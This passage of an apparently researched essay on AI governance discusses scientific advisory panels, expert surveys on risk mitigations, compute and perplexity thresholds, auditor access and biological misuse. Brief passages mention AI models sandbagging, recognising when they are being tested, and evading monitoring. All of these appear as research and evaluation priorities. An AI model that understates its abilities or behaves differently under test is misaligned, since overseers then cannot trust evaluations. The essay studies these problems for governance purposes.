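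He also gives governments little guidance on what to do while the researchers deliberate, which was the main concern of Casper and colleagues. Still, the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. The 2024 article called for strong evidence for "highly committal" policies, which would include bans. It also proposed a registry and incident reporting, but didn't specify what regulators should do. Both sides could therefore support stricter proof for bans and better reporting now. They differ more on whether governments should legally require companies to produce evidence. Casper and Bommasani both belong to the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which endorses neither man's programme.

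### What a neutral report can leave out

A panel that makes no recommendations leaves the choice open only if it describes all the serious options. The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report did not do this, because its chapter on mitigation covered only technical measures. A minister who read that chapter would have learned much about adversarial training but nothing comparable about liability, and might have concluded that her job was to choose between technical safeguards. In Pielke's terms, such a report narrows the choice as an advocate would, even though nobody intended it to.

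The 2026 edition largely corrected this, but a less obvious imbalance remains because some measures are much easier to test than others. Engineers can try a filter on thousands of prompts in a day, but nobody can run a controlled experiment on a liability law before a legislature passes it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that these instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness. A reader could easily mistake this lack of evidence for evidence that governance does not work. Panels could reduce this risk by stating, for each option, whether researchers have tested it and found little effect or have hardly tested it.

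The choice of subject also involves values, because whoever defines safety decides which kinds of work count towards it. Before the Bletchley summit, Lazar and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

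Their question applies to the 2026 report, which covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. Bengio sensibly argues that uncertainty is especially high at the frontier and that the UN panel covers the broader concerns. But people rejected by a biased hiring system will find little about their problem in the report, even though its title includes "AI safety". Nelson was a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, so at least one critic of the narrow agenda had a chance to comment on it.

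Even a definition can be controversial. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU AI Act restored the reference to design. The UN panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning people or objectives.

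Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. He says it hides the people who build and train the models, and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. He also objects to the panel's statement that modern systems learn from "experience represented by data", because the phrase makes a machine sound like a person.

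The charge is partly fair. If a company collects people's photographs to train a model, a sentence about AI learning from experience leaves out the company and its decision. But a definition doesn't have to assign responsibility if the rest of the document does. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system doesn't mention developers, but the law still imposes duties on the firms that provide the systems. Elsewhere in its report, the UN panel attributes harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", a passage that Salvaggio himself praises. The omission is most dangerous when a government copies the definition into a law that doesn't state who must comply.

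### Science and politics at the UN

Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension facing the UN's AI panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Governments want assessments that take account of their political circumstances, but scientists need the freedom to report findings that governments dislike. Too much government interference makes the science less credible, but governments may ignore the results if they aren't involved at all.

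The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity manage this tension through elaborate procedures in which governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. The process takes about three years for biodiversity and six to seven for climate. The UN's AI panel must report every year, and it completed its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting. It can also publish briefs on single topics, which according to Oweke receive less scientific scrutiny.

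A slower panel would probably make fewer mistakes but might describe models that nobody uses any more. Before the UN settled the design of its AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested publishing reports as preliminary drafts as soon as a working group approved them. Governments would get the evidence sooner but might act on a finding that later changed.

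According to Oweke, the panel's independence from governments was contentious. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts and to give the panel some administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two groups agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. The founding resolution left out detailed working rules because governments could not agree on them.

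The panel's funding has drawn criticism too. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tech Policy Press objects that the preliminary report does not give the amounts or explain how the panel manages donors' influence and members' interests. In September, Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

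The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This protects it from pressure by UN officials but not by funders or members' employers. A financial tie does not prove that anybody changed a finding, and the panel criticised OpenAI's security in its brief on the Hugging Face breach. Still, readers cannot judge the risk of bias without knowing how the panel handles conflicts of interest. Disclosure would matter even more if the panel started making recommendations, because companies would then have more to gain by influencing it.

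### Where description becomes advice

The ban on prescription is already difficult to apply. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that a "balanced approach" to governance would combine binding law with voluntary measures. It calls forums where developers, governments and scientists can talk "critical", and describes a platform based at the UN as "one promising option" for hosting them. A reader could reasonably take these sentences as advice, even though they don't order anyone to act. A UN platform would also give a larger role to the organisation that created the panel.

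Other people can also turn a description into a recommendation. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urging leaders to use the panel's evidence to act "together, and without delay". Guterres is entitled to say this because he holds a political office, but some readers will assume the experts said it. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* attributes a policy to the experts themselves, calling a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund "the Panel's proposed response" to the concentration of AI.

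Avoiding the word "should" therefore does little to keep a report neutral. Stating the goal that each piece of advice serves would be more useful. Instead of writing "Governments should require incident reports", a panel could write that governments that want to discover faults affecting many hospitals need some way to collect reports from all of them. A government that shares the goal learns what to do, and one that doesn't can reject the advice without disputing the facts. The IPCC wrote about 1.5°C this way, and doing the same would let both AI panels be much more specific than they are now.

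### A committee that does recommend

The UK's Climate Change Committee, unlike the IPCC, tells the government what to do. Parliament created it through the Climate Change Act of 2008, which also set a legal target for the country's emissions in 2050. The committee's experts recommend "carbon budgets", which are five-year limits on total emissions. In 2019 they recommended a stricter target of net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament adopted it within two months.

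Ministers can reject the committee's advice on a carbon budget, but they must publish their reasons, and Parliament has to approve the budget. The committee also reports on progress every year, and the government must respond. The committee's authority therefore comes from the law as well as from its members' knowledge. Elected politicians chose the goal, and the committee advises on how to reach it.

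This arrangement depends on continued political support for the goal. The Conservative Party, whose government introduced the net zero target, promised in 2025 to repeal the Act.

Recommendations can also succeed when no law requires governments to act on them. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended an international scientific panel, and the General Assembly created one the following year. That panel doesn't prescribe policy, but it exists partly because the advisory body was free to do so. Governments give up little by creating a panel, however. They would be more likely to ignore a proposal that restricted their own companies, unless they had to explain their refusal.

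A country that wanted a similar committee for AI would first have to choose a goal for it. Emissions are easier to work with than AI risk because governments can count them in tonnes. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that a model will help cause an epidemic, so a government could keep disputing whether it had met a target for reducing it. Parliament could start with goals that inspectors can check, such as how quickly companies report serious incidents or what share of the most capable models outsiders test before release. The committee could then use the international panels' evidence to recommend rules for meeting those goals. The UN panel is less suited to this job because there is no world parliament to choose the goal or demand an explanation from governments that reject the advice.

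## Do experts agree on which measures to take?

Several research groups have surveyed experts and found wide support for having outsiders check AI companies' work, but most of the survey questions didn't specify how strict the checks should be.

### A survey of 27 measures

The most detailed survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues), dates from 2024. Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the questionnaire. Twenty-nine of them specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and eight in critical infrastructure. About 80% worked at universities or non-profits.

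The researchers drew up a list of 37 measures from earlier proposals and cut it to 27 after a trial survey and workshop. Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks if the providers of the largest models adopted it. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN threats, and harmful bias. Respondents could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then chose the ten measures that they thought would together reduce risk most.

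Uuk and colleagues named eight priority measures, which scored well on both questions.

| Measure | Agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) | Included it in their ten | Did not call it infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% | 64% | 98% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 55% | 98% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 54% | 99% |
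| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% | 53% | 99% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors | 59–79% | 49% | 99% |
| Limits set by a third party that force a halt | 51–78% | 45% | 97% |
| Outside review of a company's testing | 63–83% | 45% | 97% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51–84% | 42% | 98% |

Seven of the eight measures are institutional, although audits and risk assessments depend on technical tests. The eighth, filtering, is a technical safeguard. Training a model to be harmless appeared in just 17% of the chosen combinations, and unlearning in 9%.

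The measures experts favored mostly let someone outside the development team check the team's work or raise an alarm. Experts did not simply prefer rules to engineering, since they rated two institutional measures, emergency drills and registering large training runs with a government, almost as low as harmlessness training.

The ratings also depended on the harm. For CBRN threats, 84% thought filters would be effective, more than said the same of whistleblower protections. Only 51% thought filters would be effective against damage to democratic processes. Support for unlearning was 50% for CBRN threats and 16% for damage to democratic processes. This fits Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people should be able to agree on whether a technological fix has worked.

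### What the respondents had to assume

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This made it possible to compare the measures without arguing about particular governments. But it probably favoured institutional measures, because weak enforcement and compliance only on paper are among their main problems. The problem with unlearning is that the technique itself is immature, which a competent regulator cannot fix.

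The high feasibility figures are also easy to misread. "Not feasible" meant only that the science was not mature enough to implement the measure robustly. The researchers counted everyone who did not choose that answer as considering the measure feasible, which would include people who answered "I don't know". The lowest figure, 91%, was for checking customers' identities. Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and some were more doubtful, questioning, for example, whether anyone could forecast a model's risks before training it.

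The survey also left out much of what worries people about AI agents, including loss of control, which was not among its four risks. Its 27 measures did not include sandboxing. The results therefore don't show which measures experts would choose to prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

Uuk and colleagues did not ask experts about the costs of the measures, so they warn that an expert who thought a measure would reduce risk did not necessarily want it adopted. They still recommend that regulators require independent audits and robust reporting. That may be good policy, but recommending it requires a judgement about costs as well as the survey's findings.

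### Agreement about laboratories in 2023

An earlier survey found even broader agreement. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts to rate up to 50 statements about what laboratories that aim to build artificial general intelligence should do. Of those experts, 51 replied.

On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement, and fewer than 5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. Seven practices each had 98% support, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits and red-teaming. Only 16% disagreed with the most opposed statement, that laboratories should not release models much more capable than any existing one.

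Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their survey statements had raised agreement. One statement said that laboratories should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Respondents could agree with this whether they would stop once a model could help a novice make a weapon or only once it could design one unaided. Another said that laboratories should register large training runs with an "appropriate state actor", without naming one. The statements also did not say when the practices should begin, so some respondents may have had the next year in mind and others a much later stage of AI development.

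The researchers rightly considered the broad agreement a useful starting point. A legislator in 2023 could learn from it that experts broadly supported outside audits, but she would still have had to decide who pays the auditor, how much of the model the auditor can inspect, and whether a bad result blocks the release. An attendee at the 2024 workshop held by Uuk and colleagues similarly wrote that audits were "only powerful if acceptable risk is defined" and if models that fail cannot be deployed.

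### Has the agreement held?

Newer studies have mostly asked different questions, so they cannot show a precise trend. Two of them used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In the standard version they see one another's reasons and can change their answers.

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 European specialists using a method designed to bring out disagreement. They published the results in *Governing rapid technological change* in December 2025. In the second round, 80% rejected the idea that EU policy should continue to rely on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Only one of the 19 people in that round worked in industry. However, 55% of the same group considered the standardisation process with industry important for keeping the EU AI Act up to date. They seem to have wanted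 companies to help write standards, but not to write them alone.

The panel agreed most strongly about enforcement. When Ojanen and colleagues asked what would keep the Act effective as technology changes, 84% considered it important to give regulators enough resources. The panel agreed less about extending the rules. On whether the EU should proactively regulate chips and computing power, 21% were against and 58% in favour, just short of the 60% the researchers required for even a low level of consensus.

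Experts may also favour a measure without expecting it to happen. In the first round, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely. Experts could therefore give a government very different advice depending on whether it asks what would be best or what is worth attempting.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, with 272 experts from 37 countries assessing 24 risks between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For nearly all of the risks, they gave high responsibility both to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. This suggests that few of the experts would leave safety to developers alone, which is consistent with the earlier surveys.

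The panel also estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. For dangerous AI capabilities, the average estimate was 21.5% if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", a reduction of less than half. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left those efforts undefined and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, so we cannot infer from the drop that any particular measure works.

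Individual estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied widely and may be too high. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those forecasters were considering far larger disasters, with about 800 million deaths. Comparing the two sets of estimates therefore cannot show whether the specialists were too pessimistic.

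Neither Delphi study repeated the 2024 comparison of 27 measures, so we don't know whether experts would choose the same eight priorities today. The evidence suggests they still agree that developers need outside oversight.

### The Singapore Consensus

For *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers tried to write a text that they could all accept. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025. The text combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with research agendas from companies, government bodies and academics. The writers revised it over several rounds of comments to bring out "points of broad consensus".

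The 2026 edition followed a similar process, with a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, worked with a 14-member steering committee that included senior scientists from China and the United States. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and their American competitors, as well as officials from the EU, India, Japan, South Korea and the UK. All took part as individuals, so their employers and governments made no commitments.

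The experts agreed on which technical problems deserve research. The 2025 edition covered three broad areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Priorities within these areas include tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

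In another survey focused on research, *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated technical problems by tractability and by how much solving them would reduce the risk of severe harm. Such ratings can help a funding agency choose between projects, but a legislator cannot use them to choose between a licence and a reporting duty.

Casper and Mindermann describe their paper as "not a policy document" and exclude research on AI policy. They do list "agreed risk thresholds" among the needs that recur across the paper's subjects. The contributors therefore agree that somebody should work out the thresholds, but they have not agreed on what they should be.

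A companion report comes closer to practical advice, with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. These include giving an agent only the access it needs, keeping records that an auditor can check, and making sure people can interrupt it. An engineer could apply these now, although the report says that methods for groups of agents are still being researched. As in the 2023 survey, the principles don't settle the difficult choices. For example, a company and a regulator can agree that an agent should have minimal access and still disagree about whether a purchasing agent needs the company's bank details.

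The Singapore Consensus also doesn't show how strongly its contributors agreed. A survey can count how many people support each measure, but the Singapore Consensus describes rounds of feedback and reports no votes. A priority that everyone considered urgent may therefore look the same as one that nobody minded including.

### Who answered and who did not

The table's 64% for third-party audits may not hold for everyone invited to the 2024 survey, because people who reply to a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than those who ignore the invitation. About 49 of the 76 respondents included audits in their ten measures. The share among everyone invited could range from 16%, if none of the 227 people who did not complete the survey would have included audits, to 91%, if all of them would have, though neither extreme is plausible.

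Industry experts were the least likely to complete the survey by Uuk and colleagues. About 12% of those invited did so, compared with about 27% of the invited academics. Only six respondents came from industry, so the results contain little about how hard the measures would be to carry out inside a company.

More industry respondents would bring a different bias, since some have a financial interest in lighter rules. The 2023 survey allows a limited test of this, because about half of its respondents worked at AI laboratories. These laboratory staff agreed with the statements more than academics or people from civil society did. They seemed less supportive of telling a government before releasing a powerful model, with an average score of 0.5 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.5 for academics. But they seemed more willing than the others to let rival laboratories examine their models. Schuett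 and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any single statement, so the survey does not show that company staff were protecting their employers.

The experts were also judging matters outside their specialities. Uuk and colleagues report ratings from all 76 people on all four risks, so most of the ratings on CBRN threats came from people who specialised in something else. None of the five fields was law or public administration. An AI researcher can judge whether an insider would notice a hidden test result, but may know no more than other educated people about the courts and employment law that determine whether a statute would protect that insider from losing her job.

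At least four people, including Stephen Casper, are named as respondents to the 2024 survey, co-wrote the 2026 Delphi study and contributed to that year's Singapore Consensus. This overlap is natural in a small field, but it makes similar conclusions from the three projects weaker evidence than they would be from three entirely separate groups.

The people most exposed to harm had little say in these surveys. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged users and affected members of the public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. But panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions, and four-fifths of them came from Europe or North America. Uuk and colleagues note that they did not seek out experts on creative work, labour markets or education.

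People affected by AI might choose different measures than experts do. A woman whose photo a stranger altered with Grok may care more about how quickly a platform removes the image than about an audit before the next release. Some respondents to the 2023 survey recognized this and suggested that the public should help decide how much risk is acceptable. Yet when Ojanen and colleagues had their panel rank priorities, citizen participation came last, even though several members praised it in their comments.

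### When agreement is informative

The agreement still has some value despite these weaknesses. Employees of OpenAI and Alibaba have different commercial interests, and their governments are rivals. If a claim about AI safety mainly served one company or country, we would expect somebody from the other side to object. When they all accept that safety tests become less reliable as models learn to recognise them, a minister has good reason to believe it, even if she cannot follow the research.

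Agreement is especially informative when it goes against people's interests. Outside audits take up laboratories' time and can reveal embarrassing faults, so support from laboratory staff in 2023 is more informative than support from academics, who would face neither problem. But the staff were giving their own opinions anonymously, and their employers may act differently.

Much of the Singapore agreement did not require such a sacrifice. Casper and Mindermann highlight "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by working together, and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Starting with these areas is sensible, but it also makes agreement easier to reach, so we learn little about whether the same people would accept a rule that delayed one company's model but not a competitor's.

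Incident reporting has perhaps the broadest support of any measure. It did well in the 2023 and 2024 surveys, and the Singapore paper lists shared reporting among the needs that recur across its subjects. Because this support comes from studies with different questions and methods, a legislature could reasonably start with reporting and expect opponents to explain why it would not work.

Agreement among experts is a poor guide to where to set a limit on risk. Suppose five experts would accept a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster and another five would accept only one in a million. All ten can agree that the law should contain a limit, but no single number will match the preference of more than five. Saeri and colleagues similarly distinguish disputes over who is exposed to a risk, which better evidence could in principle settle, from disputes over who should be responsible, which they consider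 largely a matter of values. More survey rounds would measure the second kind of disagreement more precisely, but they would not determine whose values a government should follow.

Better surveys could help answer questions about what works. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) classifies measures that others have proposed but does not evaluate their effectiveness, cost or interactions. Saeri and colleagues suggest a new Delphi study on effectiveness and tractability. The researchers could give the panel a draft rule with a specific threshold, an estimated cost and an understaffed regulator. Experts who support audits in principle would then have to say whether they still want them under those conditions.

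## What do governance and technical work need from each other?

The experts in these surveys broadly supported outside audits and limits on risk, but officials cannot enforce either without technical help. Suppose a law bans the release of any model that would substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, unless the developer has added strong protections. Applying it would require a test of how much the model helps, a way to confirm that the company tested the same model it released, and protections that work. Without a good test, companies and officials could argue indefinitely about which models the law covers, and if no protections worked, the law would in effect ban those models.

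### Technical AI governance

Researchers call work on such problems technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It aims to help people make and enforce decisions about a model, while most safety research aims to make the model behave better. For example, technical AI governance could give a regulator a reliable way to find out how a model behaves.

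Technical work sometimes shows that a new rule is necessary. For example, researchers who follow progress in AI video can warn a government that convincing deepfakes are coming. Technical work can also help officials choose between rules such as registration and disclosure, whose effects may depend on technical details. Once a rule exists, engineers can build tools to enforce it.

Policymakers often become interested in a tool before anybody knows whether it will work. By 2024 the EU, the White House and the G7 had all taken up the idea of watermarks, but Reuel and colleagues considered it unclear whether existing methods could achieve what policymakers wanted, or would still work as AI improved.

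"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" groups the unsolved problems under six abilities: assessing AI systems, getting access to them, verifying claims about them, securing them, turning legal goals into technical requirements, and monitoring the wider industry. It also warns that solving every problem on its list would not solve AI governance. Some of the goals conflict, since giving many researchers access to a model makes it harder to secure. Governments could misuse some of the tools, for example by turning a system for monitoring chips into surveillance of people who use chips legitimately. No tool will ensure that the countries AI affects have a say in decisions about it.

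### Tools for inspectors

Evaluations help a regulator decide which models need attention and whether a company has met a requirement. A high score on a biology exam is weak evidence for either decision because it does not show what a person could do with the model's help. An uplift study measures that more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Casper and Mindermann want such studies to come with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, and they want tests that still work when a model understates its abilities (sandbagging). Developers also have a reason to prefer low scores when high ones trigger expensive legal duties.

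An auditor with black-box access can only send a model requests and read its answers. This is enough to discover that the model gives dangerous advice, but not to check the training data or confirm that the company runs its filters on all traffic. Deeper access would allow those checks, but if the auditor takes away a copy of the weights, thieves could steal that copy. Secure access means letting auditors run their tests without taking a copy of the model or exposing users' private data. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train the model on them.

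Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. They would have access to systems and data comparable to what Anthropic's internal risk teams have, and would verify safety practices and report incidents. METR's review of the company's risk report, by contrast, relied entirely on the report itself. But a company that volunteers access for embedded evaluators can withdraw it, and its competitors don't have to offer any. A law could require all of them to provide access, provided that engineers have made it secure enough that companies have no good reason to refuse.

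Hardware-based verification is useful when governments don't trust each other. If two countries agreed to limit the training of powerful models, each would worry that the other had a secret data centre. Inspecting one model could not rule this out, because the other country might be training another. Chips are easier to track than models, since few companies make them and a large training run needs thousands. Engineers are therefore working on ways to verify where chips are and what kind of computation they run.

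According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors can currently use the pattern of computation to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). This may become harder as the two grow more alike. A proposed design called FlexHEG would also let a chip's owner prove that the chip had not performed certain operations, but the wider design is still at an early stage. Most available mechanisms monitor training, which is a growing weakness because developers now get much of a model's ability in other ways.

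### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers had good reasons to base rules on training compute, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Training compute was once a reasonably good predictor of a model's capabilities. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute can be measured, detected and withheld, and that few companies make the chips. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations could therefore separate a few potentially dangerous models from many ordinary ones before anyone tested them.

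Such a large training run is also hard to hide. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish 10^26 operations in 100 days.

However, a model can solve harder problems after training if it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or tries many answers and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in computing at the time of use is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in the main stage of training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and then given 10,000 times the usual computing (four tenfold increases) would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10^27. It would match models above both legal thresholds, even though its own training used too few operations to reach either one.

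Extra computing helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computing doesn't improve the results. Ord noted in 2025 that developers were raising those plateaus quickly. Few people can afford 10,000 times the usual price for every answer, but somebody planning serious harm might need only a few answers.

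A legislature could count computing at the time of use toward the threshold, but the same model would then fall above or below it depending on how long each customer let it run. Ord points out that this would regulate uses of a model rather than the model itself. He suggests a lower threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from extra computing, though this would make the rule more complicated.

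Developers have also become more efficient at training. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he warned against relying only on that threshold, which California's SB 53 uses, because it could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers because its training is more efficient, so the company is not simply asking to burden its rivals.

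His disclosure is also a problem for hardware-based verification. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that many proposals for international agreements assume inspectors can watch every group of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. At 10^25 operations, the 100-day run in the example would need only about 2,900 chips, which could be housed in many more places than 29,000 could. A commenter cautioned that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the most capable ones may have used more compute.

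Counting training operations is still easy and requires no access to the model's weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement among researchers that training-compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but cannot work as a complete system. A regulator could use a low threshold to decide which models to examine, and base the heavier duties on what evaluators find. The law would then depend on evaluations, which are slower and easier to dispute than a count of operations.

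### Limiting perplexity

A rule could be based on how good a model is rather than on how much computing went into it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He published OpenAI's own figures to encourage others to do the same.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a test passage has two words, and the model gives the correct first word a probability of 1/2 and the correct second word 1/8, the probability of the whole passage is 1/16. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the word probabilities, so here it is √16, or 4. This is the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity is better. Real tests use much longer texts, usually split into pieces smaller than words. Engineers often report the logarithm of perplexity,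 which they call loss.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

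Perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations. If a developer trains an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing, the count falls but the perplexity stays the same. A METR employee, speaking personally, made a similar point in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), calling perplexity much better than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

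Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but saw drawbacks in using it to set a limit.

The most serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5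 before the more capable o3.

The longer record supports the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet during that period, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the group's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast, starting in about April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Officials watching only perplexity could have concluded that progress at OpenAI had nearly stopped. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and the company admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

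Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure by changing training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be as capable as any other, but it has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives that text a probability of zero. Inspectors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

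Even if companies complied with it, a cap on pretraining would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point rise for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could slow progress by about half at most. That would be a large effect for a single rule, but the estimate does not account for gaming, and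 companies under a cap would probably work harder on everything it left out.

Kaplan would track loss along with three other measures: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures would make gaming harder because a company would have to distort several at once. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Kaplan also wants auditors inside the laboratories to verify the results.

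Any of these measures would need an institution to support it. OpenAI and Anthropic calculate loss on their own data and in their own units, so nobody can tell from their loss curves which company is ahead. A common limit on perplexity would require a shared test text that no developer had trained on, somebody to keep it secret, and somebody to run the test on unreleased models. A laboratory also has little reason to stop at a limit if it doubts that others will.

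### Biological misuse from end to end

Someone who wanted to use AI to cause an outbreak would need physical materials and laboratory skill as well as help from a model. Developers can directly affect only the model's help, so the other protections depend on people outside the AI industry.

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is reassuring given that Casper and Mindermann report that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests related to biological and chemical misuse. Answering questions well evidently does not mean a model can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker.

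The trial does not rule out a modest effect. If half of the 153 people had AI, and 5% succeeded without it and 10% with it, that would be about four people against eight, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The models are also more than a year old, and a trial with novices cannot measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

| Layer | Who acts | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
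| Data filtering | The developer, before training | A model learning specialist knowledge that is useful for weapons |
| Refusals and content filters | The developer or the company hosting the model | Dangerous requests made through that service |
| Access rules | Developers, following their own policy or a government's | Unvetted people using a less restricted model |
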